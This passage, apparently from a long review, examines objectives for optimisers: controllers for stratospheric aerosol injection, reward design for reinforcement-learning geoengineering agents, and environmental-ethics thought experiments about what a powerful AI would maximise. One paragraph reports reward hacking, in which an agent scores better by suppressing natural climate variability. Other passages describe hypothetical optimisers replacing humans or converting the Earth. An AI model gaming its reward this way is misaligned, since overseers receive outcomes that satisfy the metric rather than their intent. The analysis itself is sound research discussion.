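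That correction works only for quantities the controller measures and has targets for. The 2017 targets were yearly averages. Near the poles, the particles can reflect sunlight only in summer, while greenhouse gases cause the most warming in winter. To get the yearly average right, the controller made polar summers too cold and left polar winters too warm. Arctic sea ice in September grew beyond its 2020 extent, and global rainfall fell below its 2020 level. Kravitz and colleagues tested the controller only in the model they had used to design it, and they call testing it in a second model a crucial step.

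### One global temperature, several climates

A controller with a target only for T₀ could inject all the aerosol at the equator. *Identifying climate impacts from different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies in UKESM1* compares injection close to the equator with a multi-latitude controller in a British climate model. Both strategies cooled the planet by about 3 °C by the end of the century. Equatorial injection made the tropics too cold and left the poles too warm, while the multi-latitude controller kept regional temperature and rainfall closer to the target climate.

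*Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* (Brody, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for more strategies in an American model. The table shows the combined effects of 1 °C of greenhouse warming and enough injection to cancel it. The rain belt is the band of heavy tropical rain near the equator.

| Place of injection | Sulphur dioxide (million tonnes a year) | Global rainfall (mm a day) | Rain belt | September Arctic sea ice (million km²) |
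|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equator | 17.4 | −0.022 | 1.2° south | +0.5 |
| 30°N and 30°S | 10.9 | −0.007 | 1.4° south | +0.4 |
| 60°N and 60°S, in spring | 16.4 | 0.000 | 1.1° south | +1.5 |
| 30°N only | 12.3 | +0.001 | 4.7° south | +2.3 |
| Four latitudes, holding T₀, T₁ and T₂ | 11.8 | −0.014 | 0.5° south | −0.1 |

The global mean temperature is the same in every row, so a controller with only that target would score every row equally. But injecting only at 30°N moves the rain belt nearly five degrees of latitude south, and injecting at the equator takes almost 50 per cent more sulphur dioxide than the four-latitude strategy. Average rainfall changes by less than 1 per cent in every row, but regional changes can be large even when the average changes little.

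The best place to inject also depends on the model. To meet the same three targets, the controller in the 2017 simulations injected mostly at 30°N and 30°S. In the newer model that Brody and colleagues used, with lower emissions, it injected 52 per cent of the sulphur dioxide at 15°S and only 4 per cent at 30°N. They attribute this partly to how clouds respond to carbon dioxide in that model.

### Targets for rainfall and sea ice

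*Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering to include precipitation-based objectives* (Lee, MacMartin and colleagues, 2020) kept the four latitudes but changed the targets. The goal in one simulation was to restore global temperature, the position of the rain belt and September Arctic sea ice. Another replaced global temperature with global rainfall. The table compares them with a large set of earlier simulations that used the original three targets. A score of 100 means injection cancelled the whole change caused by warming, and a higher score means it overshot.

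| Quantity | Targets: T₀, T₁, T₂ | Targets: temperature, rain belt, sea ice | Targets: rainfall, rain belt, sea ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature (T₀) | About 100 | 97 | 71 |
| Hemisphere difference (T₁) | About 100 | 98 | 68 |
| Equator-to-pole difference (T₂) | About 80 | 68 | 65 |
| Global rainfall | About 140 | 148 | 99–101 |
| Rain belt | About 150 | 99 | 95–105 |
| September sea ice | Over 100 | 108 | 81 |

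Warming increases global rainfall, and reflecting sunlight reverses a larger share of that increase than of the warming itself. Enough injection to cancel all the warming therefore reduces rainfall below its original level. Injecting only enough to restore rainfall to that level leaves 29 per cent of the warming, or about 1.2 °C in this scenario.

Researchers had included T₁ largely as a proxy for keeping the rain belt in place, because the belt moves when one hemisphere warms more than the other. In the earlier simulations T₁ returned to its target, but the rain belt overshot by half. Making the belt's position a target fixed this, as Kravitz and colleagues had suggested it would.

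Lee and colleagues decline to give each strategy an overall score. That would require weights for the different goals, which they consider inherently subjective.

### Why the number of controls matters

Four injection sites give only three independent controls: the average thickness of the haze, the difference in thickness between the hemispheres, and the difference between the poles and the equator. Each target is roughly one equation in these three unknowns, so three targets can usually be met together, but a fourth will be met only by chance.

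For each degree of warming, restoring the global temperature takes an average optical depth of about 0.15. At that depth, balancing the hemispheres' temperatures takes a northward tilt of about 0.03, but keeping the rain belt in place takes about 0.02, so no single tilt can do both. Restoring global rainfall takes an average optical depth of only 0.10, so with these four sites, no choice of tilts can restore both global rainfall and global temperature.

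Some combinations of targets are also physically impossible. Aircraft can't remove particles, so they can thicken the haze at the poles relative to the equator only by adding more there, which also raises the average thickness. In the earlier simulations, this limit kept the controller from restoring more than about 80 per cent of the equator-to-pole temperature difference.

Injecting at more sites makes it possible to meet more targets at once, but not all of them. Brody and colleagues calculated the effects of different mixtures of injections at seven latitudes by adding up the results of existing simulations. They found a mixture that nearly restored T₀, T₁, T₂, the rain belt and September sea ice together, with errors smaller than natural variability. Injecting in spring at 60°N and 60°S could restore both global temperature and global rainfall, because it cools the tropics, where most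 rain falls, less than the rest of the world. But no mixture could restore those two along with any of the other targets.

People live with local weather, not global averages, and the model divides the world into about 55,000 grid cells. Seven controls can't restore them all. Brody and colleagues therefore minimised this sum for different values of a weight γ between 0 and 1:

γ × (average squared change in temperature) + (1 − γ) × (average squared change in rainfall)

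The results form a Pareto front. Both goals are convex here, so changing the weight traces the whole front, unlike in the estuary example, where weighted sums missed the best compromise. With all the weight on rainfall, the best strategy left the tropics too warm and made the poles too cold. One strategy near the middle of the front matched the existing four-latitude controller on temperature and did better on rainfall.

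The gains were small, however. Local temperatures predicted by adding up simulations were typically off by 0.09 °C, and the best strategy's temperature advantage over the four-latitude controller was no larger than the uncertainty from such errors. The improvement in rainfall would probably be detectable at 1 °C of cooling but harder to detect below that, and reaching 1 °C would probably take decades. Banning injection at the equator made little difference to the climate and reduced the sulphur dioxide injected by about 3 million tonnes a year, so the seven latitudes may provide fewer than seven useful controls. These results come from a single model; *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* (Brody, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to a second.

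### What a temperature target leaves out

Cavraro points out that reflecting sunlight doesn't remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the sea keeps absorbing it and becoming more acidic. A controller could therefore meet every temperature target while the ocean gets worse, whereas in Russell's thought experiment, repairing the ocean damaged the atmosphere.

A temperature target also doesn't measure how much warming the particles are offsetting. If emissions rise, the controller injects more and the score stays the same. By 2099, the particles in the 2017 simulation were offsetting nearly 5 °C of warming. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a war or a political decision stopped the flights, most of the offset warming could return within a decade or two. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement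 Learning Problem* (2019) lists this rapid warming among the dangers of the technique. At a given temperature, the score would be the same whether the particles were offsetting half a degree or five, although stopping the flights would cause much more warming in the second case.

Designers could add a penalty for each tonne injected or a limit on the total. Either would make the controller allow some warming to reduce the risk from a sudden stop, and someone would have to decide how much warming is acceptable.

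An objective can also protect a quantity it doesn't include. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the ocean surface in a model by 4 °C and had an optimiser choose how much to cool five bands of ocean. When the objective was the average temperature over land, the optimiser concentrated the cooling at the equator. This restored the average but replaced too much tropical rain with too little. When the objective was the pattern of land temperatures, the optimiser spread the cooling out. Neither objective included rain, but the second made the error in equatorial rainfall almost ten times smaller, with about 10 per cent more cooling effort.

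This is good evidence that an average is a risky target, since two other models given the same objective also concentrated the cooling at the equator. It is weaker evidence that a detailed temperature target would protect rainfall in practice, because the experiment directly warmed and then cooled the ocean, so the remedy was nearly the reverse of the cause. Particles that block sunlight reverse the effects of carbon dioxide less exactly, and in simulations by Lee and colleagues, rainfall and temperature responded differently. Dubey and colleagues advise checking any strategy against quantities left out of its objective.

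### Rewards for a learning controller

The 2019 proposal would replace the few global targets with a reinforcement learning agent that controls injection in 73 latitude bands. The agent's reward would be the negative of the worst regional departure from pre-industrial temperature and rainfall.

Scoring a plan by its worst region instead of the average can change which plan ranks first. Suppose one plan leaves nine regions unchanged and a tenth 3 units away from its old climate, while another leaves all ten regions 1 unit away. The first plan has the better average, 0.3 against 1, but the second scores higher under the proposed reward. This keeps the agent from sacrificing one region for the rest. It also means that improvements in other regions don't raise the reward, and that an almost empty region could determine the policy for everyone. The reward also penalises every departure from the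 pre-industrial climate, including changes that a region's people might welcome.

Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a simplified climate model. Carbon dioxide doubled at once, and every month for 30 years the agent set the amount of aerosol at seven latitudes. The reward for each month was:

r = −√(A² + B²)

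A is the average departure from the present-day temperature at each latitude, divided by the departure that doubled carbon dioxide would cause without aerosol. B is the same ratio for rainfall minus evaporation. A world with no aerosol would therefore score about −1.41 a month once it had fully warmed. The division puts degrees and millimetres on one scale, but it also makes cancelling a tenth of the change in temperature count as much as cancelling a tenth of the change in water.

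After 34 training runs, the agent scored −99 over the 30 years, compared with −124 for the best fixed, uniform aerosol layer. Quan and colleagues didn't compare the agent with controllers like the 2017 one, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than ordinary feedback.

They did anticipate a form of reward hacking. The climate varies from year to year, and each departure from the average lowers the reward, so an agent could increase its reward by making the climate steadier than it naturally is. They based the reward on five-year averages to reduce this incentive. The agent then caused no large change in variability, but in this task it still scored slightly better than an undisturbed climate would have, which means it suppressed some natural variation.

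The agent's behaviour also depended on when injection began. When it began along with the doubling of carbon dioxide, the amount of aerosol stayed nearly constant. When it began only after the planet had warmed, the agent started with almost 50 per cent more aerosol than it eventually needed, because the extra cooled the planet faster. This is optimal under the reward, which counts every month of excess warmth and does not reward caution. Quan and colleagues call this a problem because the dose would increase too quickly for anyone to test the technology and its effects along the way.

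### Who would set the temperature

Kravitz and colleagues write that choosing the objectives is a task "we are not qualified to undertake". Later researchers still needed a reference climate, and they chose different ones. The 2017 simulations aimed for the climate of 2020, Brody and colleagues for the average of 2008 to 2027, and the 2019 proposal for the pre-industrial climate, which was about 1 °C cooler.

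Governments may be able to agree on a target, partly because they have already negotiated limits on global warming and so have a common measure. A single temperature is also easier to vote on than the dam, fishery and park in the earlier example, where majority voting produced a cycle. Suppose five countries want warming of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 °C, and each likes a level less the further it is from its own choice. Then 1.0 °C beats every other level by majority vote. The better strategies are also similar, and if the early differences between them are too small to detect, governments could leave the choice of latitudes to engineers and negotiate only the amount of cooling.

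But countries care about their own weather, so they could disagree about more than the global temperature. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the original set of three temperature targets reduced rainfall over northern India, while the two newer sets increased it. All three sets dried the Amazon, and the newer ones dried it more. Brazil and India might therefore want different targets even if they agreed on the global temperature. With several targets to settle at once, majority voting can again produce cycles. Small effects are also hard to disprove, so if India blamed the injections for a failed monsoon, nobody could quickly show whether it was right.

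Injection may also begin before there is agreement on a target. The 2019 proposal warns that a powerful state could act alone and that injection could harm the Indian monsoon. Private companies are also developing the technology. One of them, Stardust Labs, employs three of the scientists behind *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026). Researchers have begun to model uncoordinated injection, and *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) cites a study of two actors who inject independently.

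If each of the five countries ran its own controller, the one that wanted the coldest planet would have an advantage. The planet would be too cold for the other four, so they would cut their injections to zero, but they couldn't remove the particles that the fifth kept adding. Unless they could stop it or warm the planet in some other way, the temperature would settle at 0.5 °C, even though four of the five would have voted for 0.8 °C instead.

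## What a goal for the whole planet would have to count

A temperature target sets how warm the planet should be, but people care about temperature because of how it affects them, their crops and other living things. An objective for the whole planet would have to count those effects directly, so its designers would first have to decide whose well-being to include.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of whose values should count "standing", after the legal term for the right to bring a case. He argues that designers can't leave this question to the machine. Even a system that polls people about what to value needs a list of people to poll, a way to measure their answers and a way to combine them. A self-driving car that learns its speed from its passengers, who gain from a quick journey, gives no standing to the people who live with its pollution.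 Baum cites a study in which self-driving cars' energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on their programming.

Environmental philosophers disagree about whether to count only people, all sentient beings (those that can feel), all living things, or whole species and ecosystems. The table assigns each view a simple quantity to maximize and shows how four plans for a valley score on it, using invented numbers.

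| Plan | Human welfare | Welfare of people and animals | Living mass (thousand tonnes) | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms and towns | 90 | 60 | 40 | 300 |
| Pasture without predators | 30 | 110 | 20 | 150 |
| Plantation of one fast-growing tree | 40 | 45 | 500 | 100 |
| Native forest | 50 | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |

Each plan comes first in one column. Adding the columns together would need weights, and goods this different may be incommensurable.

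Philosophers use thought experiments to work out what a much stronger optimiser would do if given each objective. These are not predictions, since nobody has built a system that could do what they describe.

### Human welfare

Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine's only objective be to maximise the realisation of human preferences, and *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* quotes this as typical of the field. The philosopher Bryan Norton defended a human-centred environmental ethics in the 1980s.

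One possible goal is to maximise total human welfare, summed over everyone alive now or later. DICE takes its population from UN projections, but a stronger optimiser could choose how many people there are. If 10 billion people have a welfare of 80 each, the total is 800 billion. If 100 billion have a welfare of 9 each, the total is 900 billion, so the optimiser would choose the larger population. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Maximising average welfare avoids it, but then a thousand people with a welfare of 81 score higher than 10 billion with a welfare of 80.

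Under either version, the system would preserve nature only where nothing else could provide the same benefits better. If a marsh provides flood protection and clean water worth 15, and a sea wall and treatment works on the same land would provide 16, the system would replace the marsh.

Norton replies that a human-centred ethics can count people's considered preferences, the ones they would hold after careful thought about how to live, rather than whatever they happen to want. After such thought, many people would want wild marshes for more than the services they provide. Counting these preferences raises the marsh's score, but it protects the marsh only as long as enough people care about it.

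Other defenders of human-centred objectives point out that people depend on nature. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* compares humanity to an organ in a body and concludes that harming the biosphere, the whole of life on Earth, harms humans. This is plainly true of the biosphere as a whole but harder to extend to every part, since people might never notice the loss of a rare beetle. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, accepts the dependence but objects that harm to people is an indirect signal of environmental damage and can arrive late. For example, an aquifer may drain for decades before any well runs dry.

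An objective based on interests might also miss some things altogether, such as the environment's intrinsic value (its value for its own sake), an example from *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020).

### The welfare of all sentient beings

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that favouring humans merely for being human is speciesism, a prejudice comparable to racism. If feeling is what matters, the natural goal is to maximise the total welfare of all sentient beings, an idea Baum attributes to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

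Wild animals could make this total negative. *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (Jebari and Sandberg, 2022) notes that disease, predation, injury and starvation are common in nature, and that many species produce far more young than can survive. Suppose two fish in a pond reach adulthood, with a welfare of 100 each, and 1,000 die young, with a welfare of −1 each. The pond's total is −800, so draining it would raise the total. Restocking it with 50 well-fed fish that rarely breed, each with a welfare of 10, would bring the total to 500.

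A stronger optimiser would affect more than fish. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, imagine a genie that can do anything physics allows but can't do its own moral reasoning. If people asked it to maximise welfare, it might replace them with something better at producing or experiencing welfare. Bostrom calls the extreme case "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Baum and Owe ask whether people should accept a replacement that is superior in every morally relevant way if all humans would die. They call this the Difficult Question because the intuition that more good is better conflicts with the intuition that human extinction would be a terrible loss.

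In *Animal Liberation*, Singer advised leaving wild animals alone, because people who try to change ecosystems on a large scale would probably do more harm than good. That is sensible advice for human wildlife managers, but it applies less as the optimiser becomes more competent. The philosopher Tom Regan rejected the goal of maximising total welfare. In his view, animals have rights, and no gain in the total can justify killing one animal to make room for a happier one.

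### The good of every living thing

Albert Schweitzer, the theologian and physician, taught reverence for all life, which *Ecocentrism vs. Anthropocentrism* describes as helping living beings and not harming them. The philosopher Paul Taylor gave this view, biocentrism, its most systematic defence in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He argued that a tree or a worm has a good of its own, whether or not it feels anything.

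An optimiser would need a way to add up these goods. If every organism counted equally, bacteria would dominate the total. A gram of soil can contain about a billion of them, so ten grams could count for more than the whole human population. Counting living mass instead would favour large plants. The optimiser would replace mixed forest with the few species that produce the most mass per hectare, as the plantation does in the valley. If the objective were yearly growth, the highest score might come from tanks of algae.

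Taylor would not have recognised any of this as respect for nature. The duties he described include not harming living things and not interfering with them, and replacing a forest violates both. If a designer turned these duties into a number by minimising the count of organisms that people or machines harm, the count would be lowest on a planet with nothing left to harm, and an optimiser with a long time horizon might do a great deal of harm now to get there.

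### The integrity of species and ecosystems

Ecocentrism values whole species and ecosystems, including their water and soil. Its classic source is Aldo Leopold's land ethic. *Thinking like a mountain* explains that Leopold saw people as plain members of a community of living and physical systems, not its conquerors. Holmes Rolston III, a leading philosophical defender of this view, calls the killing of a species a "super killing" because it ends a whole pattern of life.

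Holbrook, whom Baum cites, proposed maximising the fitness of ecosystems. Biodiversity is easier to measure than fitness. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) starts from a definition of diversity with three parts: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the members are divided among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Judged by disparity, saving a rodent and a frog is better than saving a rodent and a marsupial, because a frog differs more from a rodent than a marsupial does.

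Each part is easy to push too far. An optimiser that counts species could engineer thousands of new ones and keep a few of each in tanks. One that also rewards having similar numbers of each species would produce strange populations. A common index is the chance that two animals picked at random belong to different species. On a plain with 990 antelope and 10 lions, the chance is about 2 per cent. With 500 of each it would be 50 per cent, but the lions would need food brought in because there would be too few antelope to feed them.

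Baum and Owe discuss two objections to unlimited diversity. McShane imagines a world so diverse that nature has hardly any unity left. Baum and Owe reply that this is a reason to limit diversity for the sake of ecosystems, but doesn't show that diversity is no longer valuable. Boldt argues that the awe people feel at living things is a reason to protect existing species but not to manufacture new ones. He thinks the kinship among forms of life could be a reason to do either. Baum and Owe conclude that many kinds of diversity have intrinsic value, though perhaps not much compared with other goods.

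An ecosystem objective with no term for people would also treat humanity mainly as a source of damage. According to *Ecocentrism vs. Anthropocentrism*, the philosophers Arne Naess and J. Baird Callicott called for drastically reducing the human population. Callicott later argued that duties to ecosystems add to older duties to other people without cancelling them.

Most ecocentrists would say that they never proposed something to maximize. Jebari and Sandberg report that the usual view is that we have a duty to preserve and protect existing ecosystems, so creating life on another planet can't make up for destroying it here. For Rolston, an ecosystem's value depends partly on its evolutionary history, which no copy would have.

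In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) wants a future with many flourishing worlds modelled on the Earth, each different from the rest. She distinguishes this from merely sustaining life, which people might do by sending microbes to other planets. Her objective therefore counts the richness of living systems as well as their number, but she leaves open how to measure that richness.

The philosophers can answer these thought experiments by saying that a value calls for protection, but a designer still has to decide how much protection is enough. A system told to minimise the chance of any extinction is still an optimiser, so it would keep taking land and money from people for ever smaller reductions in risk.

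### Why ecocentrists might want humanity to survive

Jebari and Sandberg argue that even someone who gives human interests no weight would be mistaken to welcome the prospect of industrial civilisation collapsing, as some of its critics have.

Jebari and Sandberg's argument starts with the Sun, which brightens by about 1 per cent every 100 million years. As the Earth warms, rocks weather faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air, until most plants can't photosynthesise. Eventually the oceans evaporate and all life ends. Estimates of the time left vary widely, but they take 800 million years as a minimum and 1.2 billion as a plausible middle value.

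An advanced civilisation might delay this by reducing the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sunlight will increase by 9.6 per cent over the next billion years, and a shade in space could offset that if its builders added a section 100 metres square each year. No other species could build one. So ecocentrists, who think the biosphere is what matters, have a strong reason to keep industrial civilisation going, at least until the technology exists.

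The obvious objection is that civilisation might destroy the biosphere before it can extend the biosphere's life. Suppose civilisation has a chance p of adding a billion years to that life and a chance q of ending it now, 1.2 billion years early. Civilisation's survival then lengthens the biosphere's expected life only if p is more than 1.2 times q. Jebari and Sandberg think p is much larger, because even the worst published scenarios for nuclear winter and climate change wouldn't wipe out all life. They admit they can't prove this. They also admit that if destruction is more likely than rescue, ecocentrists may have strong reasons to prefer that civilisation collapse. Another intelligent species might evolve and extend the biosphere's life instead, but they consider that a gamble.

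The comparison counts only how long life lasts. Someone who mainly values the species alive today could agree with every step and still conclude that industry does too much harm. An optimiser that maximised the biosphere's lifespan might also end up preserving only microbes. In one model that Jebari and Sandberg cite, multicellular life ends in 0.8 to 1.2 billion years, while bacteria and similar organisms last 1.6 billion.

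The argument also works only if the discount rate is almost exactly zero. At Stern's 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit 20,000 years away counts about two billionths as much as the same benefit now. Jebari and Sandberg reject discounting for time alone, arguing that when something exists matters no more to its value than where it exists.

This conclusion would give people only limited protection if it were used to design an AI's objective. It justifies keeping humanity only to maintain the shade, which doesn't require a population that is large, free or happy, and that justification disappears once machines can run the shade alone. Jebari and Sandberg say such machines are far beyond current technology and recommend that people keep deliberating over and monitoring any project of this kind. But an optimiser would follow that recommendation only if its objective included it.

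### Earth alignment

Recent proposals for AI say much less about what to maximise. Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, ask that people develop and use AI to promote planetary stability and stewardship "for the benefit of humankind". They set three criteria:

- AI should speed the move to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it.
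- People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and AI should not concentrate power.
- AI should support social cohesion, trust and reliable information.

Gaffney and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of degree but give no scale for measuring it. If one system cuts emissions sharply but concentrates power, and another does little for emissions but spreads access widely, the criteria don't determine which is better aligned. Even the first criterion contains two standards, since "speed the move" requires a system to help as much as possible, while "not obstruct it" requires only that it do no harm.

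This is a fault only if the principle is used as an objective function. Gaffney and colleagues wrote it for governments, companies and investors. They want governments to consider classing AI systems as high or unacceptable risk if they could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. They also want companies to report environmental effects and to ask whether advertising-based business models are compatible with lower emissions.

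It makes sense to address these audiences because some of the damage falls outside any one system's objective. Beijer Institute's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) gives the example of smarter logistics, which may reduce emissions per delivery and so encourage more deliveries. If emissions per delivery fall by 20 per cent and deliveries rise by 30 per cent, total emissions rise by 4 per cent. The routing program has still met its objective, and only someone with authority over the whole business can limit the total.

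Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *ERI co-founder Owen Gaffney’s new article calls for “Earth Alignment” in AI* links the principle to a numerical goal of halving emissions every decade. This means cutting emissions by about 6.7 per cent a year, which would leave an eighth of today's emissions after 30 years. An optimiser could use this goal as a limit, but it covers only part of the first criterion and none of the other two.

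### Planet-Centered AI and wicked problems

Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that planetary problems suit optimisation at all. She relies on the distinction between tame and wicked problems that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber drew in 1973. A tame problem has a stable objective and a clear test of success. For example, turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most electricity is a tame problem, even if the calculation is hard. In a wicked problem, people dispute the objective, each intervention changes the system, and the results spread across decades and into other fields. Pérez-Ortiz writes that such problems have "no well-defined global optimum" and no safe way to learn by trial and error.

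Part of this claim is about values. Once somebody fixes a welfare function and a model, climate policy does have an optimum, and DICE finds it. What is missing is an objective that everyone accepts. The rest is about knowledge, since the model may be wrong. Pérez-Ortiz separates the two and recommends different methods for each combination:

| | People agree on the objective | People dispute the objective |
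|---|---|---|
| Causes well understood | Ordinary optimisation | A map of the wider system, and Pareto fronts |
| Causes poorly understood | Exploring possible futures, and robust plans | All of these, plus monitoring and a way to reverse the decision |

Her approach, Planet-Centered AI, is mainly a set of instructions for researchers. Before building a program, they should map the system they mean to change and write down how the program's output is supposed to improve it. They should then compare the program with simpler methods and with using no AI.

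One of her more mathematical suggestions is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in a given future. Suppose three policies score 12, 6 and 2 in a mild future and 0, 5 and 7 in a harsh one. If both futures are equally likely, the first policy has the best average, but it falls 7 short in the harsh future. The second never falls more than 6 short, so it has the smallest maximum regret. An optimiser could apply this rule today, but someone would still need to supply the scores, so the rule helps with uncertainty about the future but not with deciding what to count.

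Pérez-Ortiz also predicts that, in wicked problems, AI systems optimised for a narrow objective such as efficiency, without attention to wider feedbacks and long-term effects, are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. She wants others to test this prediction. She cites the study in which automated electric cars used less energy on the road but might cause more emissions over their lives. She also cites an audit of the social network X, which found that its engagement-based ranking amplified hostile content and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

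These cases show that the failure can happen, but not that it is the more likely result. Showing that would require a fair sample of narrow systems, including successful ones. Critics would also need to know in advance which problems count as wicked. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could dismiss every success by calling the problem tame.

The test Pérez-Ortiz proposes doesn't quite fit the claim either. She would consider the claim supported if planet-centred systems reduced rebound effects or widened a system's safe operating space, and refuted if they did not. But planet-centred systems could do better than narrow ones even if most narrow ones were beneficial, and they could fail to do better even if narrow ones were making things worse.

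Pérez-Ortiz distinguishes her concern from AI safety research, which some people say already covers long-term risks. Safety researchers, she says, ask whether a system does what its designers intended, while she asks what happens to the planet when many people carry out those intentions at once. By her standard, a perfectly aligned oil-exploration system could still be a problem for the planet.

### Biospheric AI

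Korecki introduced the idea of biospheric AI in 2024, and *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* develops a minimal version. Its premises are that AI should not harm humans and that harming the biosphere harms humans, and its conclusion is that AI should not harm the biosphere.

This is deliberately a prohibition. The paper argues that people can identify what harms the biosphere more easily than what makes it flourish, and that using AI to optimise the biosphere is misguided while people understand it so poorly. Helping one species, for instance, may damage another. The paper favours using AI to study nature instead, for example by decoding the calls of sperm whales.

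A prohibition can work as a constraint if a program can detect its own violations. The paper treats death as a normal part of nature and defines harm as large-scale destruction that living systems can't repair. It then offers two more formal definitions. One is a significant reduction in the biosphere's future possibilities, which nobody knows how to compute. The other is a reduction in the number of living beings that natural systems can support. A program could estimate that number, but bacteria would make up most of it, so clearing a forest might count as harmless if the soil stayed rich in microbes.

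The paper also suggests building AI that physically depends on the biosphere, so that the AI has no incentive to destroy it. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, describing training text about how human welfare, the biosphere and an AI system's own operation depend on one another. Its premise is that living things are a source of materials, energy technology and algorithms useful to AI, which gives a model a practical reason to preserve them. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) studies a preference for outcomes that are good for people, the biosphere and the AI system's own capability. It expresses doubt that teaching models how useful biology is will make them better stewards of the planet.

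That doubt is reasonable. A preference for outcomes in which everyone gains doesn't settle whether to dam a river. A practical reason to preserve living things lasts only while they remain useful. The argument for keeping humanity alive as the biosphere's engineers has the same weakness.

### Baum and Owe on nonhuman value

Seth Baum and Andrea Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, have done the most to bring environmental ethics into AI. Their survey of the field, *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles or in 40 of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence. Pérez-Ortiz cites higher rates of coverage, with 16 to 26 per cent of guidelines covering nonhuman life, environmental sustainability or ecological systems. Her category is broader, since a guideline can mention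 sustainability only for people's sake.

Baum and Owe (2023), in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, repeat their proposal that AI's main objective should be to help all sentient beings and the natural environment flourish, now and in future generations. This comes closer to defining a quantity to maximize than anything in Earth alignment, but it combines two of the four answers without weighting them. It therefore doesn't settle the choice in the valley between the pasture, which is best for sentient life, and the native forest, which is best for species.

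Measurement is a further obstacle. Baum and Owe point out that methods that infer values from human behaviour may not work for nonhumans, and that nobody can observe people who don't exist yet. They suggest studying how proxies could represent both. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, Baum and Owe (2023) concede that alternatives to human-centred alignment may be hard to implement.

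Their *Earth-Cosmos Binary* comes closest to a complete instruction. It would preserve the Earth and its surroundings for existing life and optimise the rest of the reachable universe for some conception of moral value. Since the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars, setting aside the whole solar system would barely reduce the resources available for optimisation. The plan also hedges against a badly specified goal. If a system told to maximise happiness filled space with worthless smiley faces, the Earth would still be here, as long as the boundary held. Baum and Owe find the case for the plan strong but not definitive, and they leave open what to maximise beyond the boundary.

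None of the kinds of objective described above would produce this boundary by itself. A system that maximised welfare everywhere would convert the Earth too, because even a gain of less than one part in 100 billion would raise the total. The designers would have to make preserving the Earth a constraint.

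## Limits and thresholds instead of a maximum

A constraint to preserve the Earth would stop an optimiser from sacrificing it for gains elsewhere. Environmental scientists have proposed more detailed limits for the planet. A planner who only has to stay within limits doesn't need an exchange rate between fresh water and income, which avoids many arguments about weights. But someone still has to choose the limits, and a system may stay within them in ways nobody wanted.

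### Planetary boundaries

Planetary boundaries are proposed limits to human pressure on nine processes that keep the Earth's climate and living systems stable. Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced them in 2009. Their reference point was the Holocene, the period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities.

According to Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, gives the status of each:

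| Status | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change; biosphere integrity; flows of nutrients such as nitrogen; novel entities, such as synthetic chemicals |
| Increasing risk | Land-system change; freshwater change; ocean acidification |
| Safe | Aerosols in the atmosphere; loss of stratospheric ozone |

All seven breaches are getting worse. Only aerosols and ozone have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). Aerosols are within the boundary globally but exceed it in some regions, such as South Asia.

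The climate boundary is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, with a zone of uncertainty up to 450. Scientists can estimate how the danger grows across that zone, but where to set this boundary, or any other, also depends on how much risk people will accept.

The breaches also make the boundaries hard to use as constraints. No plan for next year would bring all seven processes back within their limits, so an optimiser would have no permitted action, like the chiller agent when building managers gave it contradictory limits. A planner would instead have to aim to return within the boundaries, and decide which to return to first. Large plantations that absorb carbon, for example, would reduce the pressure on the climate but use more land, water and fertiliser, so the planner would still need weights or priorities to trade one boundary off against another.

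### Functions with no substitute

The main argument for limits instead of prices is that some ecological functions have no substitute, so people must maintain each of them separately. Economists call this view strong sustainability. Under weak sustainability, each generation must pass on at least as much total capital as it inherited, but it may replace natural capital, such as forests and fish, with machines and knowledge. DICE takes the weak view, since it lets enough extra cars make up for a lost reef.

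Suppose M is manufactured capital, N is natural capital, and both start at 100. If welfare is √(M × N), it starts at 100 and is still 100 if N falls to 1 and M rises to 10,000. If welfare is instead the smaller of M and N, the same fall in N reduces it to 1, however much M rises. The economist Herman Daly illustrated this second case with fishing, where extra boats don't increase the catch once fish are scarce.

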